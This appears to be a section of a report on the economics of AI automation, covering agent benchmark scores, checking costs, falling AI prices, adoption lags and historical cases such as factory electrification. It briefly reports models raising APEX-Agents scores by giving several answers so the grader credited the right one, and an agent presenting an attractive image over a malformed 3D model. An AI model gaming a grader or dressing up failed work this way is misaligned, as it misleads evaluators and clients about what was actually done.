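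The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, its Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of this gain comes from giving agents more time and software. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The latest ones had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications.

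An agent with a success rate of 15.8% could still be worth paying for if checking its work costs little. Suppose a client always tries Fable 5 first and hires a freelancer when it fails. If the successes are spread evenly over cheap and expensive projects, the client saves an average of about $100 in freelancer fees per project. Evaluators in the original study took 11.4 minutes per judgment, which might cost $10, so the client gains if a run of the agent costs less than $90. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 a project for Fable 5, so whether the client gains depends on how much of that a typical run uses.

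Two details make this calculation less favorable. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, but these were cheaper than average and made up only 1.2% of the total dollar value. If Fable 5's successes follow the same pattern, the saving drops from $100 to about $48. The evaluators also had a professional's finished version for comparison, and a client without one would take longer to check the work or miss more errors.

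Some failures are easy to miss. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture supposedly showed was malformed and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work.

Using another AI to check the work has been only partly successful. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it so that its overall pass rate for earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human evaluators passed, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the human share. Having a second agent criticise the work before delivery did improve the results. So agents can correct some of their mistakes on this kind of work, but a firm that relied on the automated judge instead of human checkers would have accepted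 a lot of bad work.

The Index has no human error rate because it uses the professional's work as the standard. Freelancers sometimes deliver late or submit work the client rejects, and a full comparison would count these failures.

Agents do much better on office work. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI, had investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers write 480 tasks that took people an hour or two. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) ran each agent eight times on each task and counted a run as a success only if it met every criterion. The best agent scored 24.0% on a single attempt.

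In repeated runs, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 23.0% of single attempts. It succeeded at least once in eight tries on 40.0% of the tasks, and all eight times on 11.0%. A firm that could recognise a right answer at little cost could run the agent eight times on each task and get close to 40% of them right. Without such a check, the firm couldn't tell which 23% of the answers to use.

By the time Mercor tested Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same benchmark, the best single-attempt score had reached 49.6%. Some of the rise in scores may have been spurious. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) explains that in July 2026 Mercor discovered that models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one. The grader looked for the right answer and ignored the wrong ones. A banker who received three valuations of a company would still have to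 check which was correct.

Mercor cut the benchmark to 240 tasks, clarified them, and stopped giving credit for hedged answers. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 68.6% on the new version. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, succeeding on all four attempts at 56.3% of the tasks. The leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX newsletter* has since put Google's Gemini 4 Argon first, at 82.4% (±4.3 points). These scores aren't comparable with the earlier 24.0% because the tasks and the grading changed. For the old 480 tasks, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* lists top scores of 67.9% in law, 67.3% in consulting, and 55.7% in banking. Those are probably average shares of criteria met, which give credit for unfinished work.

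A score of 82.4% still means that more than one task in six is wrong. Brand and Burnham expect high scores on such tests to change professional jobs rather than replace them, partly because each test task is a single, self-contained request, without the back-and-forth of real work. They expect people to spend more time planning, delegating and checking. As the AI's work gets cheaper, checking makes up a larger share of the total cost.

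### Self-driving cars and the last 1%

In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about the value of incomplete systems. Yudkowsky said that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had very few applications because it was not quite right and not quite complete. He compared it to a self-driving car that does well in 99% of road situations, and said such a car was economically almost worthless. Christiano replied that GPT-3's main problem was that it was "really dumb", which mattered far more than whether it covered every case.

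The compounding calculation gives Yudkowsky's claim some support. If a trip contains 100 separate situations, a car that handles 99% of situations meets an average of one per trip that it can't handle, and completes only 37% of trips without trouble.

What that costs depends on what the car does next. Suppose a taxi driver costs $12 a trip. If the driverless car always stops safely and a remote assistant sorts things out for $5, the car saves $7 a trip. If one such situation in 10,000 ends in a $20,000 crash, the crashes add $2 a trip and the car still saves $5. If it is one in 1,000, they add $20 and the car loses $13. The car handles 99% of situations in all three cases. (A fair comparison would also add the human driver's crashes to the $12.)

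An operator can also avoid the situations that the car handles badly. Yudkowsky conceded that the 99% car would work, and bring large gains, in a new city fenced off and built for it. Robotaxi companies take a cheaper approach by choosing the areas they serve and employing remote staff to help cars that get stuck.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that autonomous vehicles have reached mass-scale deployment with promising early safety records, while other robots still struggle in unstructured surroundings. The cars' deployment counts against the idea that a car must be able to drive everywhere before it is useful. It doesn't refute the narrower claim about the 99% car, because the cars now in service may handle far more than 99% of the situations on their routes. The long wait for them fits Yudkowsky's view that most of the value comes from eliminating the last few failures.

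Christiano's reply fits language models better. Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly between 2024 and 2026, while the best agents still failed most freelance projects and a substantial share of professional tasks. Customers evidently pay for systems that are far from complete if they are capable enough. Many of the failures on the Remote Labor Index also came from general weakness rather than from rare cases. When the index launched, evaluators' most common complaint was poor quality, which affected about 45.6% of the agents' work.

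The two men's examples differ in who can catch a mistake. Someone who asks a language model for a draft can read it, then fix it or throw it away. A passenger in a self-driving car can't check a turn before the car makes it, and a safety driver who watches the road all day costs as much as an ordinary driver. Coverage matters most where catching a failure in time is expensive or impossible.

Mass deployment doesn't show that robotaxis make money, either. The cost of a ride includes the vehicle and its sensors, cleaning, insurance, empty trips between passengers and the remote staff. A company that needs one remote assistant per car saves almost no labour by removing the driver. If one assistant can look after 20 cars, the company saves 95% of the driver's labour, and whether it makes money then depends on how many paid rides each car completes in a day.

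## Estimating when a method will pay, and whether to wait

A method that loses money today may make money in two years if its cost keeps falling. Suppose a task costs *C* with AI, a user breaks even at a cost of *B*, and the cost falls by a factor of *f* each year. After one year the task costs *C* ÷ *f*, after two years *C* ÷ *f*², and after *t* years *C* ÷ *f*^*t*. Setting that equal to *B* and taking logarithms gives the crossing time, the number of years until the user breaks even:

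*t* = ln(*C* ÷ *B*) ÷ ln(*f*)

If the task costs $40 and the user breaks even at $1, the cost will reach that point in 2.3 years if it falls fivefold a year, or in 0.9 years if it falls fiftyfold a year.

A mistake about today's cost moves the date only a little. If the cost is $80 rather than $40 and falls fivefold each year, it takes five months longer to reach $1. A mistake about *f* matters much more, because a cost that only halves each year takes 5.3 years to fall from $40 to $1.

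The break-even cost *B* can also fall, because once an older and cheaper AI system does most of the job, a new method is worth only what it adds. If *B* halves every year while the method's cost falls fivefold, the ratio of cost to *B* shrinks by a factor of only 2.5 a year, and the method takes 4 years to break even instead of 2.3.

### The part of the cost that doesn't fall

Cheaper computing does nothing for the wages of the person who checks the result. Suppose $0.80 of the $40 pays for human work. To bring the total down to $1, the other $39.20 has to fall to $0.20, which is a 196-fold fall instead of a 40-fold one. If *H* is the human part, the crossing time becomes

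*t* = ln[(*C* − *H*) ÷ (*B* − *H*)] ÷ ln(*f*)

| Human work per task | Years if the rest falls 5 times a year | Years if the rest falls 50 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| $0.40 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| $0.80 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| $0.95 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| $1.00 or more | never | never |

At the start, human work is only 2% of the cost, so it is easy to overlook. But if it costs $1.00 or more, the method never breaks even, however cheap computing gets. Halving the cost of the human check from $0.80 to $0.40 would bring the break-even date forward by about eight months in the fivefold case.

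### How fast AI prices are falling

Published estimates of *f* run from less than 2 to 900. Most of the disagreement comes from what each one measures.

The highest figures are for the price per *token*, the unit of text, often a word or part of one, that AI providers bill for. Epoch AI studied six benchmarks over three years and found that the token price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. The fastest falls all came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI is less sure that those will continue.

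A user pays for tasks, though, and newer models often use many more tokens per task because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In an example from the business school IMD, the price of a unit of AI work falls from $1 to 10 cents, but a job that took one unit now takes 50, so the bill rises from $1 to $5.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with this by multiplying each model's token prices by the tokens it used to complete a benchmark. They covered April 2024 to November 2025 and focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Among these models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The result is best supported for science questions, where they had 138 prices for 93 models, compared with only 21 prices for software engineering.

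Prices fell at different rates even within one benchmark. On the science questions, the price of scoring in the highest band fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of scoring in the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7.

A later Epoch AI report, *The Plunging Price of Thought* by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, also counts the tokens used. It tracks the cheapest model that can reach each score on five benchmarks, and estimates that the price of reaching a given score has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of about 13 a year. In one of its examples, given in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, OpenAI's o3 answered science questions to a certain standard for an average of $0.30 each in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna met the same standard for $0.0004.

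The cost of a capability falls more slowly as it ages. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost of reaching a given score drops about 66% a quarter when models first reach it and 32% a quarter two years later, or about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. A cost 40 times too high would take ten months to fall far enough at the first rate and 2.4 years at the second, so anyone using the formula needs to know how long ago a model first managed the task.

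One possible reason for the slowdown, which Emberson and Roodman did not test, is that the first seller of a new capability charges a premium until competitors catch up, and that premium can disappear only once. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate out this effect by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers have little room for a markup. After also removing the fall in hardware prices, they estimated that better algorithms contributed a factor of about 3 a year. This rate is safer to project than one that includes shrinking profit margins, although hardware will probably add to it.

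In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated how the price of a given capability changed between January 2025 and July 2026 across the whole market, rather than among only the cheapest models. He matched 21,024 list prices to a capability scale built from benchmark scores. The price fell about 40% a year, or by a factor of 1.7, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the fall came in two months when important new models entered his data, and he found no fall in the first seven months of 2026.

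The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, also had a result for the price per completed task. He withdrew that result in November because the estimates were too uncertain to show whether the price had fallen or risen. He had taken the number of tokens each model needs per task from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and applied it to every earlier month. His data also include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold figure.

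| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year | Years for a cost 40 times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Token price of a fixed score | 9 to 900 times | 0.5 to 1.7 |
| Emberson and Roodman | Lowest cost of a fixed score, counting tokens used | 13 times | 1.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a fixed score among the most efficient models, counting tokens used | 5 to 10 times | 1.6 to 2.3 |
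| Zhu | List price per token across the market, adjusted for capability | 1.7 times | 7.2 |

Which row to use depends on whether the buyer will switch models. The middle two rows suit a buyer who keeps switching to the cheapest model that is good enough, and Pplware points out that real users don't do that. A buyer who stayed with one model would do far worse. Zhu found that the list prices of models already on sale fell only about 7% a year, and at that rate a 40-fold gap would take half a century to close. Switching also takes work, because somebody has to test the new model on the firm's own tasks.

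All these estimates also rely on benchmarks. If developers train their models to do well on those benchmarks, the price of reaching a given score will fall faster than the price of useful work.

### When the clock starts

The crossing time starts when a model can first do the task well enough, and until then the cost may be rising. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best models got 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. So a task that only the newest model can do may be very expensive at first.

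The philosopher Toby Ord thinks forecasts based on METR's time horizons leave out this cost. By his figures, models grew 4,000 times larger over seven years, and the number of times they run per task rose about 100,000-fold. In another essay, he argued that the cost of running models would be a lasting burden because developers pay it on every use. Epoch AI replied that the burden might not last, because the dollar cost of reaching a given capability falls so quickly.

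Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because Ord's concern applies to work at the edge of what AI can do now, while Epoch AI's reply applies to work that was at the edge two years ago. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed measuring the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing for less than a set fraction of what a person would cost. It finds that successful runs are more likely to be affordable on longer tasks. This measure would be more useful to a buyer than a time horizon alone.

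### Why users don't all adopt at once

So far we have considered only one user with one break-even cost, but real users differ. A law firm that bills $400 an hour gains more from an hour saved than a charity that relies on volunteers, and large firms break even sooner than small ones. Economists describe adoption among such varied users with a *threshold model*, in which each user adopts as soon as the cost falls below their own threshold.

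Suppose the typical user breaks even at $1 a task, and about two-thirds of users break even somewhere between $0.20 and $5. The cost starts at $40 and falls fivefold a year. If thresholds follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and everyone adopts the moment it pays, adoption goes like this:

| Year | Cost per task | Share of users who have adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40.00 | 1% |
| 1 | $8.00 | 10% |
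| 2 | $1.60 | 39% |
| 3 | $0.32 | 76% |
| 4 | $0.06 | 96% |

Adoption takes about four years in this example, even though nobody is slow, badly informed or afraid of change. The 90% who haven't adopted after a year would all have lost money if they had.

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches published the classic study of this kind, on hybrid corn in the United States. Hybrid seed gave better harvests, but breeders had to develop separate varieties for different growing conditions, and seed companies went first to the areas where they expected to sell the most. Farmers in Iowa could therefore buy suitable seed years before farmers in Alabama. Once the seed was on sale, farmers switched faster in places where it added more to their profits. The national figures combined these local histories into one gradual rise.

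In 1966, Paul David applied the idea to the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. Cyrus McCormick patented his reaper in 1834, but farmers in the American Midwest didn't buy reapers in large numbers until the 1850s. David explained the delay by the size of their farms. A reaper cost the same whatever the size of the field, but saved labour on every acre. To use made-up numbers, a reaper that cost $20 a year and saved 50 cents an acre would need 40 acres of grain to break even. If harvest wages rose until it saved 80 cents an acre, it would need only 25. David argued that rising wages and larger grain fields pushed many farms past the break-even point in the 1850s.

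Alan Olmstead disputed this account in 1975. He argued that farmers shared reapers and hired them from one another, so a farm well below the threshold could still use one. He also pointed out that the machines improved a great deal between the 1830s and the 1850s. Some farmers may therefore have been waiting for a better reaper rather than for bigger fields.

Olmstead's objections suggest that thresholds alone may not explain slow adoption. If two neighbours with 20 acres each can share a machine, the relevant size is 40 acres. Similarly, one supplier can serve many firms that are each too small for their own AI system. If the product improved during the wait, counting from its invention exaggerates the delay. The best evidence for a threshold is the order in which people adopt. If those with the most to gain adopt first, cost is a plausible reason for the others to hold back. If even they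 haven't adopted, some other problem is holding adoption back.

A company can also fail by expanding into markets where its method doesn't yet work. In the comments on AVC's *Only Ten Years Too Early*, the venture capitalist Fred Wilson says that Kozmo, a delivery company of the dot-com years, was profitable in New York and Boston when it collapsed. He says it failed because it expanded into 18 other markets, most of which weren't dense enough for the service to work. If he is right, Kozmo, often cited as an idea ahead of its time, was early in most of its markets but not in New York or Boston.

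### Two dates for the same hardware

The roboticist Hans Moravec applied two cost thresholds to AI in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He projected that a $10 million supercomputer would have the computing power for humanlike intelligence before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. The prices differ by a factor of 10,000 and the dates by about 20 years, which implies that the cost of computing falls by a factor of about 1.6 each year.

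Moravec explained in a later essay why the second date matters more for ordinary work. The owner of a multimillion-dollar machine will use it for scientific calculations that no person could do, rather than for ordinary work. Replacing ordinary labour with a machine makes sense only when the machine costs less.

Moravec assumes that each user needs a whole machine, as David's farmer did. Cloud computing has made this less true, because thousands of customers can now share an expensive machine and each pay for a few seconds of it. Language models reached the public that way, before a $1,000 computer could run the best of them. Moravec's second date still matters for uses that can't share a machine, such as a robot that has to work without a network connection.

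### What waiting is worth

Even after a method passes break-even, an investor may do better by waiting. Suppose a project costs 100 and is equally likely to turn out to be worth 160 or 60. It is worth 110 on average, so investing now gains 10 on average.

Now suppose that the investor will learn within a year whether the figure is 160 or 60, without having to invest. If it is 160, they invest and gain 60. If it is 60, they keep their money. A 50% chance of gaining 60 is worth 30, or about 27 today at a discount rate of 10%. Investing now is worth only 10. The difference of about 17 is the option value of waiting, which comes entirely from avoiding the bad outcome.

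An investor who can wait should therefore invest now only if doing so would be both profitable and better than investing later. To outsiders, a method that investors are waiting on looks the same as a neglected one.

The main argument against waiting is that a rival may take the opportunity first. If a rival has a chance *p* of taking all of it during the year, waiting is worth (1 − *p*) × 27, which falls below 10 once *p* passes about 63%. If the rival would take only half of the gain, waiting is still better even when the rival is certain to enter. The pressure to move early is therefore strongest in markets where one company captures nearly all of the gain.

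The investor also has to learn something by waiting. If they would know no more in a year, the delay only reduces the investment's value from 10 to about 9. Often the investor doesn't know whether customers will use the product, and nobody can find out until someone offers it to them. A small trial may then be the best choice. If a trial costs 5 and gives the answer at once, it is worth 25, which is more than waiting a year is worth if the chance of losing everything to a rival in that time is above about 8%.

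### Waiting for something better

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that rapid progress can slow adoption, because people may sensibly put off buying a new technology they expect to improve soon. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* raises the question of why anyone would sign up for an AI service now if a better and cheaper one is only weeks or months away.

Whether to wait depends on how much of the purchase the buyer would have to throw away. A larger version of the document firm from earlier in this report, with 100,000 documents a year, can buy the $300,000 custom system or pay $30,000 to set up a general model that costs $0.50 a document to run. It expects that in a year, another $30,000 will set up a general model that costs $0.10 a document. The other costs and savings are the same as before, and discounting is left out.

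| Choice | Year 1 | Years 2 and 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the custom system and keep it | −$60,000 | $480,000 | $420,000 |
| Wait a year for the cheaper model | $0 | $490,000 | $490,000 |
| Set up today's model, replace it in a year | $190,000 | $490,000 | $680,000 |

The custom system would make money, but the firm would make more by waiting, so it is right not to buy it. It would make still more by using today's general model in the meantime, because that model recovers its set-up cost within months. Rosenberg's effect should therefore be strong for AI that needs a large investment up front, such as a custom system or a fleet of robots, and weak for AI that a firm can rent by the month and replace.

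Developers face a similar choice when they train models. In a discussion published by Epoch AI, one speaker explains that chips and algorithms keep improving, so a training run that starts later goes faster. Suppose a run would take 24 months if it started today, training speed triples each year, and a run can't be upgraded once it has started. Waiting nine months would cut the run to about ten and a half months, so the model would be ready about four and a half months sooner. The speaker adds that pressure to release products quickly also keeps runs short.

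### Being right about everything except the date

Gwern argues in *Timing Technology* that people often foresee a technology correctly but earn almost nothing from it because they can't tell when it will arrive. His main example is Stewart Brand's 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers described much of the networked, pocket-sized computing that people now use every day. Hardly any of the people in the book got rich from these ideas. The rewards mostly went to others who tried the same ideas a few years earlier or later, when the ideas had become practical.

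People had imagined virtual reality by the 1950s, and companies spent heavily on it decades before it worked well. Jaron Lanier, one of its pioneers, blames the delay on the cost of sensors, displays and batteries. No virtual-reality project could have lowered those costs alone. The small, sharp screens that headsets needed got cheap because manufacturers were making them for billions of smartphones.

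Experts may not warn anyone that their field is too early. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, said that researchers don't much want to publish a paper concluding that their field is useless for now and should shut down for 20 years.

It is also hard to bet on a technology without betting on a company. The United States had 272 car makers in 1909. Three came to dominate the industry, and two of those later went bankrupt. An investor who was certain in 1909 that cars would succeed could still have lost everything by choosing the wrong manufacturer.

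Gwern's evidence consists of striking stories, and he doesn't count how often people who waited for a forecast date did well. One of his own stories also counts against his argument. Luckey claimed that somebody could have built his headset for a few thousand dollars in 2007 and about $500 in 2008, but that nobody was paying attention. If so, virtual reality was early in the 1990s and neglected by 2008, and someone tracking component prices could have noticed the change. But a founder has reasons to tell the story that way, and a headset that could be built in 2008 might still not have sold at a profit.

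The crossing-time formula is meant to estimate the missing date. It works best when the obstacle is a cost with a measured trend, and even then the range of estimates is wide. A startup whose service costs 40 times too much, with enough money to last three years, will survive to break-even if costs fall by a factor of 5 each year. If they fall at Zhu's rate, a factor of 1.7 each year, the money runs out about four years too soon. In 1999, Wilson's firm put about $10 million into a cheap internet device that turned out to be ten years early, and he warns that trying to wait out such a mistake is "very costly".

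Gwern advises funders to keep returning to good ideas that have failed, at increasing intervals. A venture fund might back a new attempt 2.5 years after the last failure, then after 5, 10 and 20 years, or each time the cost of computing falls tenfold. This limits the losses on an idea that never works and still lets the fund back one that has become workable. A tenfold fall takes 1.4 years if costs fall fivefold a year, and 4.5 years at Zhu's rate.

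Gwern also suggests a different purpose for attempts that are bound to be early. Charles Babbage spent years on mechanical computers that nineteenth-century technology couldn't make practical. Gwern thinks he should have aimed to show that a programmable machine was possible and that slow, bulky mechanical parts held it back. Others would then have known which part to improve and when to try again. A team that abandons an AI product today can leave a similar record by publishing what each task cost, how much of that cost was human work, and what customers would have paid for the product.

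## Why use and measured gains arrive late

A method can take years to spread even among firms that would profit from it today. With a general language model, the document firm in the earlier example would gain $72,000 a year, or $6,000 a month. Before it gains anything, it has to connect the model to its files, standardize records that clerks have kept in different formats, run the new system alongside the old one, train the staff, and decide who is responsible for the model's mistakes. If this work takes nine months, the firm misses out on $54,000. A manager with more urgent problems may not start the work at all.

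Firms also can't adopt a method if they don't know it could help them. Suppose a method would be profitable for every firm in an industry, 1% of firms use it, and each user persuades one more firm every year. The share of users doubles each year, but after five years it is only 32%. The other 68% would all profit from using the method, unlike the holdouts in a threshold model.

Rules can delay a profitable method or make it unprofitable. If a hospital has to wait a year for a regulator to approve software that reads scans, the rule adds a year to the adoption lag. If the law requires a radiologist to read every scan anyway, the software saves no reading time and may not break even while that law stands. If the hospital is liable for the software's mistakes, it also has to add the expected damages to the cost of each scan.

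### How factories switched to electricity

The standard example of a long delay is the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David (1990) used it to argue that computers, too, would take decades to show their full economic effect. He wrote that an observer in 1900 might have said that dynamos, the machines that generate electricity, were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics!" In 1899, electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what happened on the factory floor during those decades.

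In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Belts and pulleys carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a room or the whole factory.

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery the following year. Early adopters just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw its power from a dam upriver, but the work inside did not change.

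During the 1890s, some manufacturers divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and short shaft. They could then shut down one group while the others kept running, which typically saved 20% to 25% of the coal. But fuel was usually no more than about 3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving on fuel reduced total costs by less than 1%.

The big gains came from putting a separate motor on every machine. Owners could then remove the overhead shafts and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Cranes could move through the space that belts had filled, the rooms were brighter and cleaner, and a motor failure stopped only one machine. In 1901, a professor who had gathered manufacturers' reports said that output often rose 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, and manufacturers with disappointing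 results were probably less likely to report them.

Factories were slow to give each machine its own motor, partly because this often took five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving the whole group with one motor. Toolmakers still designed machines for belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products. Factories also generated most of their own electricity until the utilities expanded in the 1910s. Few manufacturers knew how to get the most out of motors, so in 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend them motors and do the engineering for free. Workers had to adjust too, because they could now control the pace of work, which the steam engine used to set, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

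Owners were also reluctant to scrap equipment that still worked, often for good reason. Suppose a steam system costs $30,000 a year to buy and install, spread over its life, and $60,000 a year to run. An electric system costs the same to buy and install, but only $50,000 a year to run. Someone building a new factory would choose electricity, at $80,000 a year instead of $90,000. An owner who already has the steam system has paid for it either way, so they compare $60,000 with $80,000 and keep it. In practice, utilities had more success with new factories than with firms that already generated their own power.

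Devine's figures show how long it took for output to respond:

| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | Rise in output per hour of work over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 72% |

Electric motors provided more than half of factory power before output per hour rose sharply. Output per unit of capital fell for forty years, then rose by about half in the 1920s. Devine attributes much of the change to separate motors for each machine, which became the most common arrangement only around then. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) also credits the new kind of factory.

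A lot else changed after the First World War, so the timing alone doesn't prove them right. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) offers a more direct comparison of manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Those that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that didn't.

Only part of the period from 1883 to the 1920s was adoption lag, because electric power, like the mechanical reaper, had to improve first. In 1891, steam was still cheaper for factories that used a lot of power, so electricity was early for them. A factory owner in 1895 also couldn't buy the system that transformed factories in the 1920s, because the machine tools and the cheap power from utilities didn't exist yet.

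### Why measured productivity falls before it rises

A firm's figures can get worse while it reorganises. Suppose a firm has 100 workers and produces $10 million of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods to prepare data and write new procedures for an AI system. When they return to their usual work, the system makes every worker 15% more productive.

| Period | Recorded output | Recorded output per worker | Work on the new system |
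|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 million | $100,000 | none |
| Years 1 and 2 | $9 million a year | $90,000 | $1 million a year |
| Year 3 onwards | $11.5 million a year | $115,000 | none |

After two years, the firm is $2 million behind, and it takes another 16 months to catch up. Anyone who checked at the end of the second year would conclude that AI had made the firm less productive.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the *productivity J-curve*, after a line that dips and then climbs. They attribute it to measurement, because statisticians count a new machine as investment but miss most of the spending on new procedures, better data and retraining. In the example, the ten workers produce something worth $1 million a year, but the statistics record only a fall in output.

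Later, the statistics overstate the productivity gain instead. From year 3, the firm is using $2 million worth of data and procedures that nobody counts as inputs. If upkeep and a normal return on these come to 20% a year, $400,000 of the extra $1.5 million pays for the earlier investment. The true productivity gain is $1.1 million, or 11% instead of 15%.

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for this pattern in individual factories, using US Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021 and other records on tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. They measured *total factor productivity*, which compares output with all recorded inputs, such as labour and equipment. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between factories) in a factory's score on their index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower productivity.

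Plants choose whether to use AI, so that figure could reflect other differences between the plants. The researchers therefore also used a method designed to isolate the effect of AI, and estimated a loss of about 44%. That estimate applies only to plants whose decision depended on whether they had enough AI expertise, and the researchers warn that it isn't typical of well-prepared firms.

The later gains were smaller and less certain. Among younger plants, the same difference in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Greater AI use was also associated with 0.8% growth in employment over four years in which employment across manufacturing fell 1.5%. But these gains were measured only among businesses that survived. If two of ten plants making 100 units each close and the other eight grow to 110 units each, the survivors have grown 10%,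 but total output has fallen from 1,000 to 880. The researchers also don't know exactly when each plant started using AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they can't tell when a typical plant recovers its losses.

The productivity dip after AI adoption appears to be a real loss, not mainly a measurement problem, so better statistics wouldn't make it go away. Plants that adopted AI built up stocks of half-finished goods, bought robots and cut staff, and their profits suffered too. At older businesses, about half of the productivity loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well. A firm that expects only a temporary dip in its figures may therefore underestimate what the change will cost.

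The study covers industrial AI from before ChatGPT's release. A firm that pays monthly for a language model has less to install and can cancel if the model doesn't work, so its dip may be much shallower. That advantage shrinks if the firm rebuilds its whole operation around the model.

### How far firms have got with AI

*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026) reports that only 22.8% of American manufacturing plants used any AI in 2021. The figure is much lower when weighted by how intensively plants used AI. Adopters tended to have cloud computing and predictive software already, so they had made some of the complementary investment. Plants most often named cost and the lack of a suitable use as barriers, followed by a lack of expertise. "No suitable use" could mean that AI can't help the plant or that nobody there has worked out how it could, and the answers don't show which.

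This figure measures only the first step, whether a plant uses AI at all. The Census Bureau also regularly asks firms across the economy whether they use AI, and a yes reveals equally little about how much they use it. A firm where a few people use a chatbot can give the same answer as one that has reorganised all its work around AI.

McKinsey's annual survey looks at a later step, when firms move from trials to wider use. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. This fits the earlier calculations, which favoured large firms.

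Even in organisations that are scaling agents, most departments may not be using them. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of all respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisations were scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. The online survey, conducted in May and June, received 1,719 responses from 97 countries. Respondents were describing their own organisations, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

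Profits come later still. In the 2025 survey, 39% of respondents reported any effect of AI on their organisation's earnings before interest and tax (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, the figure was 37%. Use at large firms had grown quickly, but the share seeing an effect on profits hadn't. We would expect this during the dip of a J-curve, but also if many of the projects never make a profit, and we can't tell from the survey which is happening.

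Two studies of software development show where gains are held up inside a firm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company under a "2x" mandate. AI came to write about 90% of its *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to the code. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of developers reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to about 84%.

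For every 100 changes the company used to handle, it now handles 310. It used to leave 11 of those 100 without human review. At the new review rate, about 99 of the 310 go unreviewed, nine times as many. The share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly, so there is no sign yet that the drop in review has let in more bad code. But developers undo only the mistakes they notice, and code that is hard to maintain may cause trouble years later. Once the company sped up the writing, checking became the bottleneck, and changes written by AI took 22% longer from start to finish than comparable changes by the same developers.

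*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how AI tools affected both the writing and the release of code. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compares those who adopted AI tools with similar developers before and after adoption. Together, three generations of tools increased coding activity by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%.

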